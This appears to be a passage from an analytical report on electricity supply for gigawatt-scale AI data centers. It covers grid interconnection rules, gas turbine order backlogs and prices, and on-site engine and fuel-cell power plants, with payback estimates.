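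The critics are probably right that PJM's slow studies in past years affect supply today. PJM says a plant that could be running by June 2027 would most likely have joined the queue between 2015 and 2021, when studies were slow. But since 2020, developers have also canceled about 24 GW of projects that had signed connection agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas plants. The gas plants alone would have covered the 2027/28 shortfall even if PJM had accredited them at half their nameplate capacity. Faster studies won't help much if developers keep canceling so many approved projects.

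PJM has asked FERC to let it hold a special auction for additional supply to meet a capacity shortfall (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). Separately, FERC has let PJM give faster reviews to power plants of at least 250 MW that can start within three years, up to ten a year for two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*). Twenty plants of the minimum size would add 5 GW. Most would start running around 2029 or 2030, and only if their owners can get turbines.

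The shortage varies by region. ERCOT forecasts that it won't have enough power to meet demand in the summer of 2028. California has a surplus of more than 2.5 GW above its reliability standard, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026), a legal blog, and expects data centers to add only 1.8 GW of demand by 2030. A single 2 GW campus there would use most of the surplus.

### New rules for large users

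Federal regulators have spent the past year trying to speed this up. On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for co-location, in which a power plant and a large user share one connection to the grid. It found the existing rules too vague for anyone to know what such a project had to do. PJM must offer these users three new kinds of transmission service:

- Interim service: the campus takes non-firm power until the utility finishes the upgrades for full firm service.
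- Firm contract demand: the campus gets guaranteed power up to an agreed limit, and covers the rest itself.
- Non-firm contract demand: the campus has an agreed limit, but PJM may cut the supply.

A developer building 1 GW of computing beside a 700 MW gas plant might buy 300 MW of firm contract demand. The grid would then need upgrades for 300 MW instead of 1 GW. The campus would have to cut its load whenever the plant failed, or buy more grid service as backup. In June 2026 FERC settled some of the rates and terms for the three services, but it rejected parts of PJM's proposal and asked for another filing.

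On June 18, 2026, FERC issued similar orders to all six grid operators it regulates. Each had to show that its existing rules for large users were fair or propose better ones. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer that draws 50 MW or more at a single site, takes power at more than 69 kilovolts and doesn't share a connection with a power plant. The orders changed nothing immediately for a 1 GW applicant. FERC said it didn't want to disrupt existing deals, and told PJM to allow time for agreements close to completion.

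The orders also leave out much of the country. The law firm White & Case notes that they apply only to regions with a grid operator, and that FERC has left a separate proceeding open for the other regions. Memphis and Atlanta are in parts of the Southeast where utilities run their own grids, and Abilene is in Texas, where FERC has little authority. Of today's five largest campuses, only New Carlisle and Prometheus are in a region the orders cover.

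PJM already had its own plan to connect large users quickly on an interim basis and, in a shortage, cut their supply first unless they had brought new power plants with them. On October 9, FERC rejected most of it. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission thought the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. The decision removed what might have been the quickest way onto PJM's grid for a 1 GW applicant without its own plant, but it also spared the applicant from having its supply cut first.

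The six grid operators answered the June orders between November 13 and 19. PJM's proposal, called Fast Energization, would study power plants and large users together and take one year instead of two. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. Even if FERC agrees, the process won't start until late 2027, and the first projects won't finish it until 2029, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026). A 1 GW applicant in the first group would still have to wait for upgrades after that, so full firm service before 2030 looks unlikely unless the site needed very few.

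Some customers think the plan would make delays worse. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the combined queue would slow down both new power plants and new customers. Miller works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want connections, so the objection carries some weight. At present a utility can add a large customer without sending it through PJM's queue for power plants. A campus that joins a combined study could have to wait for the slowest plant in the group. PJM would reply that it plans to screen out weak projects early with stricter financial requirements. PJM also concedes that study time is the only part of the delay its planners can influence.

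*Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026) reports that PJM would open its three new services to any qualifying large user, including those without a power plant next door. Customers would have to cut their load within five minutes of an instruction. Missing one instruction would bring a 120-day suspension, and missing a second would end the service. A campus without its own generators would have no power during the suspension. The filings are a better authority on these terms, because Gayed writes an investment newsletter and recommends shares in a turbine maker.

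MISO would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 to apply, and would make customers pay for upgrades even if they never built the site. SPP would spread no more than $25 million of a large user's upgrade costs across its region. If upgrades cost $1.2 billion per gigawatt, as in Buckeye's example, a 1 GW applicant in SPP would pay for about 98% of them. These terms should discourage speculators but would hardly affect a company about to spend $38 billion, which would gain from having fewer speculators ahead of it in the queue.

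SPP has moved faster than the other grid operators. In January 2026 FERC approved SPP's new process for power plants that exist only to serve a large user nearby. According to Climate Solutions Law, the plant must be within two substations of the user, and the main study takes 90 days. For a 1 GW campus, the rules allow a plant with at least 1.25 GW of accredited capacity. The plant's connection ends after five years unless the owner applies for an ordinary one. The process could save years for a developer who already has turbines, but would save very little time for one who hasn't ordered any.

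In Texas, ERCOT is moving from studying large users one at a time to studying them in batches, as most grid operators already do with power plants. A 1 GW applicant would share the cost of major upgrades with the rest of its batch, be less affected if another applicant dropped out, and get its results at the same time as the others. Batch studies don't add power lines or power plants, however, so applicants might learn sooner that there aren't enough of either.

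### Non-firm service and flexible demand

The grid has to be big enough for its busiest hours, which means much of it sits idle the rest of the time. Works in Progress reports that 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half of 2024. A campus on non-firm service gives up power when demand peaks, so the utility can connect it before finishing grid upgrades.

ERCOT already connects power plants early and tells them to reduce output when the lines are full, which is a large part of why its plant queue moves faster than any other. SPP got permission in June 2026 to do something similar for large users, who can take non-firm service for up to seven years while they secure enough generating capacity and wait for upgrades. A 1 GW applicant in SPP can therefore already use an option that may not be available in PJM until late 2027.

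Ostrovsky thinks the US grid could take 76 GW on such terms if data centers gave up 0.25% of their annual consumption. That is more than twice the data center growth that PJM expects by 2030. For a campus running constantly, giving up 0.25% is equivalent to switching everything off for 22 hours a year, or running at half load for 44 hours.

The cost of the 22 lost hours looks small. Servers and networks for 1 GW cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. At that rate, 22 hours cost about $13 million. Leaving the same equipment idle for a year while the campus waits for a firm connection would cost about 400 times as much.

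The 76 GW estimate depends on some generous assumptions. It treats the gap between ordinary and peak demand as room for new users, which assumes that the power plants that meet the peak can also run at other times, when owners would normally take some of them out for repairs. It also assumes that the spare power can reach the campus. As flexible users fill the hours of low demand, each new one has to accept more power cuts than the last. The estimate is best read as an upper limit on what the existing grid could take at that level of cuts, and a particular site might have no room at all.

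There are also practical objections to relying on data centers to cut their load. PJM notes that more than 90% of data center load is continuous, and wants better evidence that AI computing is as flexible as its supporters think. PJM's riskiest hours are also moving toward winter mornings, and a long cold spell could bring many of a year's cuts within a few days, which is harder to plan around than scattered hours. The July 2026 incident showed that data centers can drop off the grid almost instantly, and that doing so without coordination is dangerous. SPP normally limits large users to changing their load by 20 MW a minute. At that rate a 1 GW campus would take 50 minutes to shut down, ten times as long as PJM's proposed rule would allow.

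Non-firm service may also mean cuts for far more than 22 hours a year. According to Gayed, under four of the November filings, non-firm users would have their supply cut automatically when the wholesale price of electricity passed a set level: $25 per megawatt-hour in SPP, $100 in MISO, $200 in New York and $250 in New England. Prices above $200 are fairly rare, but prices above $25 are common, so if the SPP figure is right, a campus on SPP's non-firm service could face cuts in many ordinary hours.

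Most of these problems are easier for a campus with some generation of its own. An analysis reported by RTO Insider found that large data centers connect much faster when the developer agrees to be flexible and also secures part of the capacity it needs. A campus with its own generators could accept the utility's cuts and keep its computers running, so developers have a reason to buy generating equipment even where they expect to get a grid connection eventually.

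## Large gas turbines and their order books

Whether a developer or a utility builds it, a gas power station big enough for a gigawatt campus usually needs heavy-duty turbines, which are large gas turbines made for power stations that each produce up to several hundred megawatts. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan make most of them, and all three have enough orders for several years of work.

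### Simple-cycle and combined-cycle plants

A gas turbine works much like a jet engine. A compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, burning gas heats the air, and the hot gas expands and spins a set of blades attached to a shaft. The shaft drives both the compressor and a generator. In a simple-cycle plant, the exhaust, still at around 600°C, goes up a chimney. A combined-cycle plant first uses the exhaust to boil water, and the steam drives a second turbine, which supplies about a third of the plant's electricity without burning more gas.

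The best heavy-duty turbines convert a little over 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity in simple cycle, and over 60% in combined cycle. A campus drawing 1 GW would burn 2.5 GW of gas at 40% efficiency and 1.7 GW, a third less, at 60%. (These figures, and all other sums, ratios and projections in this section without a cited source, are this report's own calculations.) Simple cycle suits plants that run only at peak times or have to start soon. A campus runs all year, so the fuel savings usually justify the extra cost of combined cycle.

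A combined-cycle plant typically takes three years to build, compared with one or two for a simple-cycle plant, because it also needs a boiler, a steam turbine and a cooling system. Some owners run the gas turbines alone at first and add the steam equipment later.

A turbine is delivered well before the plant produces power. GE Vernova (2026) said on its July earnings call that a heavy-duty turbine might need another 18 months on site after leaving the factory in Greenville, South Carolina. An aeroderivative turbine, which is smaller and derived from a jet engine, might need six months.

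### Why the factories expand slowly

In the most advanced turbines, the gas reaches the first row of blades at about 1,600°C, a couple of hundred degrees above the melting point of the metal. The blades do not melt because cooler air flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating insulates the outside. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as single crystals, since cracks tend to start at the boundaries between crystals. Few foundries can do this without scrapping too many blades, and the same foundries supply jet engine makers. The rotor of a heavy-duty turbine contains steel or nickel-alloy parts weighing many tons, and only a few companies have presses big enough to forge them.

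GE Vernova's expansion shows how long each step takes. By July the company had installed 325 new machines in its gas turbine factories, and it expected to have about 400 by the end of the year, largely enough to make 20 GW of turbines a year. The next increase depends on castings and forgings that suppliers will deliver in 2027 for turbines shipping in 2028. The company also started hiring about a year before it needed the extra workers, so that they could train alongside experienced ones.

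The makers could probably expand faster if they were willing to risk more money. In the first half of 2026, GE Vernova returned about $4 billion to shareholders and spent $1.4 billion on research and capital investment. Siemens Energy earned €4.1 billion in its best year yet (Dobler, *Siemens Energy verdient im Rekordjahr 4,1 Milliarden Euro*, 2026) and will buy back up to €9 billion more of its own shares (Windkraft-Journal, *Alle Finanzziele erreicht*, 2026). Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity for large turbines between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2030, but is spending only a little over ¥100 billion ($635 million) on it. The industry has reason to be cautious, because the last boom, around 2000, ended in a collapse of orders that left factories half empty for years.

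Expansion plans have grown anyway. In October 2025 Utility Dive reported that Scott Strazik, GE Vernova's chief executive, saw no justification for going beyond 20 GW a year. Nine months later GE Vernova (2026) was planning 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The company is funding the increase with customers' down payments and will build the extra machines in its existing factories. If orders fall, it could use some of the capacity for overhauls. Its largest model, the HA, needs a major overhaul every four years when it runs continuously, and the company expects to need part of its factory space for that work by the mid-2030s.

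### What the makers have sold

GE Vernova reports both firm orders, which are purchases with a delivery schedule, and slot reservations, which hold a place in future production for customers who aren't ready to order. GE Vernova (2026) told an investor conference that customers with reservations had often paid a deposit of 20% to 25% of the turbine contract, but didn't necessarily have a construction contractor yet. The company turns a reservation into an order only when the project has a firm schedule, including its gas pipeline and its builder.

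| End of | Firm orders (GW) | Slot reservations (GW) | Total (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 33 | 29 | 62 |
| December 2025 | 40 | 43 | 83 |
| March 2026 | 44 | 56 | 100 |
| June 2026 | 53 | 63 | 116 |

The totals for 2025 come from the results GE Vernova (2026) presented in January. Reservations made up 34 of the 54 GW added in the nine months to June, so nearly two thirds of the growth came from customers who could still withdraw by forfeiting a deposit.

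New business may now be slowing. GE Vernova (2025) told investors that it had signed 8 GW in the first quarter of 2025, 9 GW in the second and 12 GW in the third, and expected a figure in the low 20s for the fourth. It signed 21 GW in the first quarter of 2026 (GE Vernova, 2026) and 20 GW in the second. *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026) reports 52 GW signed in the first three quarters, which leaves about 11 GW for the third, roughly half the pace of the first two. If the company shipped 5 GW that quarter, as planned, it had about 122 GW under contract at the end of September.

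Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* describes the same change in its headline. One slow quarter could mean demand is easing, or only that customers hesitate to commit to a machine they won't receive until 2031. GE Vernova nevertheless raised its year-end forecast from at least 125 GW to at least 130 GW.

Siemens Energy had about 69 GW on its books in mid-2026. Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines, according to Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*. Adding GE Vernova's June figure brings the total for the three makers to 220 GW. This total is rough, because GE Vernova's figure includes aeroderivatives and Mitsubishi's excludes its smaller machines.

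Takao Tsukui, who heads Mitsubishi's American business, expected world demand for gas turbines to pass 100 GW in 2026 for the second year running, according to 凤凰网's *三菱重工：美国AI数据中心需求拉动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026), a Chinese account of a Nikkei Asia interview. He also expected demand to stay strong into 2027. By Mitsubishi's count, demand in 2025 was the highest since 2000.

New customers won't have a good choice of delivery dates until 2031. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reported in July that GE Vernova was taking reservations for that year. The company expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold most of its output through 2030 and more than half of its output for 2031. Tsukui described Mitsubishi's schedule for 2029 and 2030 as tight, so a few places may remain. A turbine delivered in 2031 would need 18 months of work on site and would start producing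 power in 2032 or 2033.

### Prices

GE Vernova priced its orders in the first half of 2026 more than 20% above those of late 2025. ServerNews reports that the company expects its average price per kilowatt for all of 2026 to be nearly 50% above the 2025 average. Part of that increase comes from customers buying more aeroderivatives, which cost more per kilowatt, and from some orders including more steam equipment. Mitsubishi's contract prices rose about 20% in a year, which is probably closer to the increase for a comparable machine. Tsukui blamed labor, materials and interest rates. Sellers with full order books can also charge more, and the profit margin of GE Vernova's power business rose by 3.2 percentage points in a year, to 18.8%.

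The most quoted price is $2,500 per kilowatt, an analyst's estimate for American gas turbine orders in October 2025. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, called it a practical illustration of the market. That price must cover much more than the turbines. GE Vernova's equipment backlog was worth $88 billion in June, including $41 billion of grid equipment such as transformers. Even if the other $47 billion were all for gas turbines, the 53 GW of firm orders would average under $900 per kilowatt. The $2,500 figure makes more sense as the cost of a finished combined-cycle plant, including its steam turbine, buildings and construction labor. At that price, 3 GW of plants would cost $7.5 billion.

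### How many years of work

GE Vernova's 116 GW equals 5.8 years of output at 20 GW a year. The industry also uses this ratio. An analyst on the July call recalled the company saying it might add capacity once its contracts passed about five times its yearly output.

The ratio overstates the wait because output is rising. Suppose GE Vernova ships 10 GW in the second half of 2026, 20 GW in 2027, 24 GW in 2028, 27 GW in 2029 (a guess between its published targets) and 30 GW in 2030. It would have shipped 111 GW by the end of 2030 and all 116 GW about two months later, after 4.7 years instead of 5.8. It would fill the firm orders alone by the end of 2028. But the company is signing new contracts faster than it ships turbines. If the total reaches 130 GW at the end of this year, shipping it all would take until almost the end of 2031.

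Reservations can also lapse. If customers gave up a third of the 63 GW, GE Vernova would finish the remaining work only about eight months earlier. The deposits make cancellations on that scale unlikely while demand is strong, but they are still possible because many gas projects fail late, as the cancellations in PJM's region show.

The 5.8-year average describes how much work the company has, but it is a poor guide to any one buyer's wait. Each contract has its own delivery date, so when a customer gives up a turbine due in 2028, the maker can offer it to someone who arrived last month. A buyer's wait can therefore depend on whether a customer with an early date is willing to give it up.

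### What one campus would need

No maker publishes a figure for world output, but it can be estimated from GE Vernova's. The company has about half of the three makers' combined backlog. If it also accounts for half of world output, the world makes about 40 GW a year; if it accounts for only a third, the world makes about 60 GW. A campus that needed 3 GW of turbines would take between 5% and 7.5% of a year's world production, which is equal to 15% of GE Vernova's present annual output or 10% of what the company plans for 2030. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova shipped 29 turbines totaling 3 GW, only enough for one such campus.

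A 3 GW load needs roughly 3 GW of gas turbines. A combined-cycle plant would need only about 2 GW, because its steam turbine would supply the rest, but spare machines to cover breakdowns would add back some of the difference.

The industry can't supply every planned data center with gas turbines. According to 凤凰网, Goldman Sachs expects American data centers to need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Meeting all of that growth with new gas turbines would take 17.5 GW of turbines a year, roughly 30% to 45% of world output. Other buyers want them too. GE Vernova has about 100 gas turbine customers in some 25 countries, and Strazik mentioned strong demand in Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Mexico.

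A single campus needs only a small share of the total turbine supply, and if its owner can outbid other customers, they will be the ones who go short. A turbine shortage could therefore limit the total power available to AI without making the biggest campuses any smaller, which matters for a facility cap. It could even favor big campuses if the companies that build them can pay the most.

#### Paying more

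Turbines are a small part of the cost of a campus. A site with 3 GW of facility power has 2.1 to 2.5 GW of IT power, so at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power it costs $81 to $95 billion. Three gigawatts of turbines at $900 per kilowatt cost $2.7 billion, or about 3% of that. If turbine prices doubled, the campus would cost about 3% more.

Waiting can be far more expensive. Idle servers and networks cost $5.2 billion a year per gigawatt, so leaving this campus without power for a year would waste $11 to $13 billion. An owner with chips already in the building could pay several times the normal price for turbines that arrived a year sooner. If the delay were foreseeable, a careful owner would buy the chips later and lose less.

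The makers have limited freedom to accept such an offer because their early slots already belong to customers, many of them utilities that will buy parts and repairs for decades. Service contracts make up half of GE Vernova's $176 billion total backlog. Delaying a utility's turbines by two years to make room for a data center developer would put some of that business at risk.

#### Buying a slot from another customer

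A developer can instead try to buy a slot from a customer who has reserved one. Three gigawatts is about 5% of GE Vernova's reservations, and some of the customers holding them have no builder yet. A reservation made at 2025 prices is worth more today than it cost, so a customer whose project has stalled could sell it at a profit instead of losing the deposit.

Some slots would not suit an American campus, because the largest turbines spin at a speed matched to the local grid and makers build different models for each speed. The speed is 3,600 revolutions a minute in the United States and 3,000 in most of Europe and Asia. The turbine maker may also have to agree to the transfer of a slot.

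There is little evidence that slots change hands. Developers resold turbines they no longer needed after the boom of 2000 ended, but that was during a glut. In the present shortage, there is no public price for a slot, and the makers don't report transfers in their results. A few private deals could supply one campus without showing up in any published figure, but it would be much harder to supply ten campuses that way.

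#### Using a utility's order

The easiest way to get a turbine early may be to become the customer of a utility that already has one on order. Meta didn't have to order turbines itself for the three combined-cycle plants, totaling about 2.3 GW, that the utility Entergy proposed mainly to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. Louisiana's utility regulator approved the plants in August 2025.

Arrangements like this make the data center share of the order books look smaller than it is. GE Vernova attributes about 20% of its 116 GW under contract to data centers and the rest to traditional customers. That 20% is about 23 GW, enough for nearly eight campuses of 3 GW each. But some of the traditional customers are utilities buying turbines to meet demand from data centers. Counting those orders, the data center share must be higher than 20%, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

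Mitsubishi's chief executive, Eisaku Ito, expects more developers to take this route. *Off-grid costs will push data centers back to utilities* (Penrod, 2026) reports his argument that the expense of running without the grid will bring them back. He also thinks a shortfall in the expected demand would have a limited effect on Mitsubishi, because data centers aren't the only reason electricity use is growing. Mitsubishi sells large turbines to utilities, so it has an interest in both claims. The point about cost is still reasonable, since a utility can share spare plants among many customers, while a lone campus has to pay for its own.

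### Does the backlog block new plants?

People who see turbines as a hard barrier can point to delivery dates. A developer who orders from GE Vernova today gets a machine in 2031 and power a year or two after that. Smaller makers offer limited relief. The chairman of Kawasaki Heavy Industries told Nikkei Asia that its small and medium turbines were booked about five years ahead. Construction firms are scarce too, and Strazik described customers still trying to secure them for the early 2030s. On this reading, any large gas plant that doesn't already have a turbine slot won't be running by 2030, whatever its owner is willing to pay.

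The opposite reading, which fits the view of Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, starts from how turbine makers and their customers have responded. GE Vernova raised its 2030 target to 30 GW within a year of seeing no need to exceed 20 GW. In September, Strazik said the company was speeding up its additions of gas turbine capacity by 50% this year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. New competitors are also winning orders. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders. Some customers now buy aeroderivative turbines to run first, with heavy-duty machines to follow in the early 2030s.

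GE Vernova's Strazik considers supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines balanced over the next five or six years. He is a seller addressing investors who worry about another glut, and he calls the market balanced even with some customers waiting until 2031. Still, his view suggests that the company doesn't expect to have many buyers it can never supply.

For the largest campuses, the production schedule supports the more relaxed view. A heavy-duty turbine has to leave the factory by about mid-2029 to be running by the end of 2030. On the schedule assumed above, GE Vernova alone will ship about 67 GW between July 2026 and mid-2029, and a 3 GW campus would need 4% or 5% of that. Nearly all of those turbines already have buyers, but the buyers include data center developers and utilities that want data centers as customers.

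The timing is much worse for a company that hasn't made a plan yet. If it decides in 2027 that it wants 3 GW of heavy-duty turbines running by 2030, it will have to take over machines that somebody else has ordered, find a utility that already has turbines on order, or start with smaller turbines.

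## On-site power from smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells

Developers who can't get a heavy-duty turbine or a grid connection in time can build a power plant out of smaller machines. These come in three main kinds: aeroderivative turbines; reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a car engine; and fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. (Sums, ratios and conversions below that have no named source are calculations done for this reference.)

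### The machines compared

Most figures in this table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the upper unit sizes for turbines and the lower unit sizes for engines. The turbine and engine efficiencies are typical manufacturers' ratings.

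| | Aeroderivative turbines | Reciprocating engines | Fuel cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit size | 30–60 MW, a few up to 115 MW | 0.5–4.5 MW (high-speed) or 5–20 MW (medium-speed) | 0.325 MW |
| Lead time, late 2025 | 18–36 months | 15–24 months | No standard figure |
| Installation | 2–4 weeks | Weeks for small engines, up to 10 months for large | Weeks |
| Efficiency | 36–41% | 42–50% | 49–57% |
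| Installed cost per kilowatt | $1,700–2,000 | $1,700–2,000 | $3,000–4,000 |
| Emissions besides carbon dioxide | Nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide | Very little |
| Main makers | GE Vernova, Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Power | Jenbacher, Caterpillar, Cummins, Wärtsilä, Bergen, Everllence | Bloom Energy |

The turbine lead times may already be out of date. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues were describing turbines as sold out, with no openings until after 2030. Their description doesn't distinguish between aeroderivative and heavy-duty turbines, so a new buyer of either might wait much longer than 36 months.

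An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine with a lengthened shaft, a generator, mufflers and a gas supply. It can go from cold to full output in five to ten minutes. Buyers have been able to get one sooner than a heavy-duty turbine because the design already exists, two trucks can carry it, and ordinary crews can install it. The two to four weeks in the table probably cover only the machine, since GE Vernova allows six months between the factory and first power. Aeroderivatives need the same scarce blades as larger turbines, which limits how fast production can grow. Some newcomers are trying to get around this limit. ProEnergy rebuilds old engines from Boeing 747s. Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a generator, took an order for 1.2 GW from Crusoe while it was still testing the machine.

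Industrial turbines are similar to aeroderivatives but are designed from the start for use on the ground. They produce roughly 5 to 50 MW each, cost a little less and take about 20 minutes to start. SpaceXAI rented 16 MW models for its first Memphis site.

In a reciprocating engine, burning gas pushes pistons that turn a crankshaft, which drives a generator. Only the hottest parts need nickel or cobalt alloys. The rest is iron, steel and aluminum, so engine makers depend much less on the foundries that delay turbine production. Many companies already make suitable engines, because small ones closely resemble diesel backup generators and large ones are much the same as ship engines. Utilities seldom want them, which leaves more for data centers. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers of on-site generating equipment with orders of several hundred megawatts from off-grid data centers,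 up from 12 a year earlier, and most of the newcomers make engines.

In a fuel cell, oxygen ions pass through a hot ceramic layer and react with hydrogen taken from natural gas, producing electricity, water and carbon dioxide. Bloom stacks cells of about a kilowatt into 325-kilowatt cabinets, which crews can set on concrete pads and connect within weeks. Bloom still had machines to sell when the turbine makers had filled their order books, and it can add factory space quickly. Permits are also easier to get because the cells don't burn the gas. After the developer of Stargate New Mexico replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells, expected emissions of nitrogen oxides fell by about 92%. But fuel cells are expensive, and the stacks last only five or six years. They are also unproven at the scale of the New Mexico campus, which plans 2,450 MW. In late 2025 the largest working plants were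 in the tens of megawatts.

Smaller machines don't remove the manufacturing limit for a very large campus. INNIO, which makes Jenbacher engines, could produce 3.5 GW a year in 2025, so a 2.3 GW order would take eight months of its output. The New Mexico plant would take nearly 15 months of Bloom's output at the 2 GW a year that Bloom aimed to reach by the end of 2026. But INNIO plans to make around 10 GW a year by 2030, and Caterpillar is nearly tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level. These machines could therefore power a campus of several gigawatts, though its owner might have to reserve most of one maker's production for a year or buy from several makers.

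### How much spare capacity a campus needs

An off-grid campus has no utility to cover a breakdown, so it needs spare generators. Engineers call a plant N+1 if it can lose one generator and still carry the full load, and N+1+1 if it can still do this while another is out for maintenance.

Small machines make spare capacity cheaper to provide. A campus that draws 2 GW from 400 MW heavy-duty turbines needs five to carry the load and two spares, or 40% more capacity than it uses. With 30 MW aeroderivatives, two spares add only 3%. Two would be too few in practice, because more than two of nearly 70 machines will sometimes be down at once. Spare capacity for a large fleet is therefore better sized by the percentage of capacity that can be out of service at once.

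OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is the largest engine-powered data center with a permit in Cleanview's records. Vantage Data Centers is building it, Oracle will own the chips, and VoltaGrid will run the power plant. The campus will have 1,400 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts facility power at about 2,000 MW, because Texas summers are hot and closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than evaporative cooling would.

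Published descriptions of the plant differ. Holbrook and colleagues describe more than 500 Jenbacher engines of 4.25 MW each. VoltaGrid's October 2025 order was for 2,300 MW. Thomas (2026) reported in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that Texas issued a permit on November 19, 2026, for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW.

| Version of the plant | Nameplate capacity (MW) | Spare margin over 2,000 MW |
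|---|---|---|
| 500 engines of 4.25 MW | 2,125 | 6% |
| Order of October 2025 | 2,300 | 15% |
| Permit of November 2026 | 2,582 | 29% |

A 6% margin would probably be too small. If each engine is out of service 8% of the time for repairs or maintenance, 460 of the 500 engines would be available on an average day. They could supply 1,955 MW, less than the 2,000 MW the campus needs at full load. With 620 engines, about 570 would be available and could supply around 2,370 MW. These figures assume that engines fail independently, but a break in the gas supply could stop all of them.

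The 29% margin may also be slightly too high. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier*, which uses the campus's other name, lists up to 250 engines of 3.22 MW and up to 370 of 4.80 MW. If the larger model produces only the 4.25 MW that Holbrook and colleagues give, the plant's capacity is 2,378 MW and its margin is 19%. VoltaGrid may also install fewer engines than the permit allows.

Running so many engines takes a lot of labor. At full load, about 480 would run at once. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, as Pandey and colleagues assume, the staff would carry out about 2,100 services a year, or 40 a week.

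#### Whether Shackelford is running

On September 10, 2026, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would "imminently start operations" at the campus. There is no public sign that it has, and Thomas still described the site as under construction on November 20. VoltaGrid had an earlier permit for 210 engines and 709 MW, so it could have started part of the plant without waiting for the new permit. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* reports that 197 of those engines were for primary power and 13 for backup.

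The developers had promised the first building in the second half of 2026. Cleanview saw no generating equipment in a satellite image from April, and estimated from the pace of work at Abilene that first power would come between late 2026 and the second quarter of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives August 2027 as the date when the first 140 MW building will be fully operational. The dates differ partly because a developer can hand over a building months before its tenant has installed and tested the chips. Even so, "imminently" looks at least several months too optimistic.

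### What the plant costs and what a gigawatt earns

Holbrook and colleagues say a power plant for an off-grid campus with 1 GW of IT power typically costs about $5 billion. By comparison, they say an AI company can earn up to $100 billion a year from 1 GW by selling access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software use the models. They put the gross margin at over 90%.

The plant's payback time in days is its cost divided by yearly income after running costs, times 365. With a 90% margin, $100 billion of revenue a year leaves $90 billion, and the plant pays for itself in 20 days.

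If revenue were a fifth as much, $20 billion a year, repaying $5 billion would take about six months, compared with 101 days if the margin stayed at 90%. A 90% margin on $100 billion implies costs of $10 billion a year. Most of those costs would remain if customers paid less, leaving about $10 billion a year.

The lower revenue figure is probably closer to the average. At the higher figure of $100 billion per gigawatt a year, the 15.1 GW of IT power that Epoch AI tracks would earn $1.5 trillion a year, far more than the AI industry takes in. The higher figure may be right for chips that only serve paying customers, but chips that train new models or serve free users earn little or nothing directly.

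A company that only rents out chips also earns much less than one that sells access to its own models. In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated rental income at $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Servers and networks lose about $5.2 billion of value a year, so $11 billion of rent would leave $5.8 billion. That would cover the cost of the power plant in about ten months, not counting fuel, staff and interest.

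The $5 billion cost is also uncertain. Shackelford would have 1.84 GW of engines for each gigawatt of IT power, which would cost $3.1 to $3.7 billion at late-2025 prices. Price rises since then, batteries and electrical equipment could account for the rest. However, Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* quotes Crusoe's chief executive as saying that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. A typical building without chips or a power plant costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt. The power plant may not account for all of that $8 to $10 billion difference, but if it did, the payback at $20 billion of revenue would take up to a year.

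Even without counting revenue, a plant that gets installed chips running a year early saves about as much as it costs, because it avoids $5.2 billion of idle hardware.

Fuel costs matter less to developers than starting early. A campus drawing 1.3 GW all year from engines that are about 43% efficient would spend around $360 million on gas at $4 per million British thermal units. Machines 30% less efficient would add about $160 million to that bill. The owner could easily afford the extra cost to start a few weeks sooner, which is why developers buy machines that a utility would reject as too inefficient.

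The cost can still stop a project, because the company that pays for the plant often isn't the one that earns the revenue. A developer has to put down deposits on generators before it has a tenant, and the tenant wants to see a credible schedule before it signs. VoltaGrid and similar companies deal with this by owning the plant and selling the electricity under long contracts. Large AI and cloud companies can back such contracts with credit that small developers usually lack.

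### From announcements to working plants

In its first count, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* found 46 American data centers planning 56 GW of their own power, about 30% of all planned data center capacity in the country. Developers announced 90% of those projects in 2025. The total reached about 90 GW by June 2026 and over 100 GW by October (Thomas 2026, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*). Much less of this capacity has reached the later stages of development.

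| Stage | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, United States | Over 100 GW | Thomas, October 2026 |
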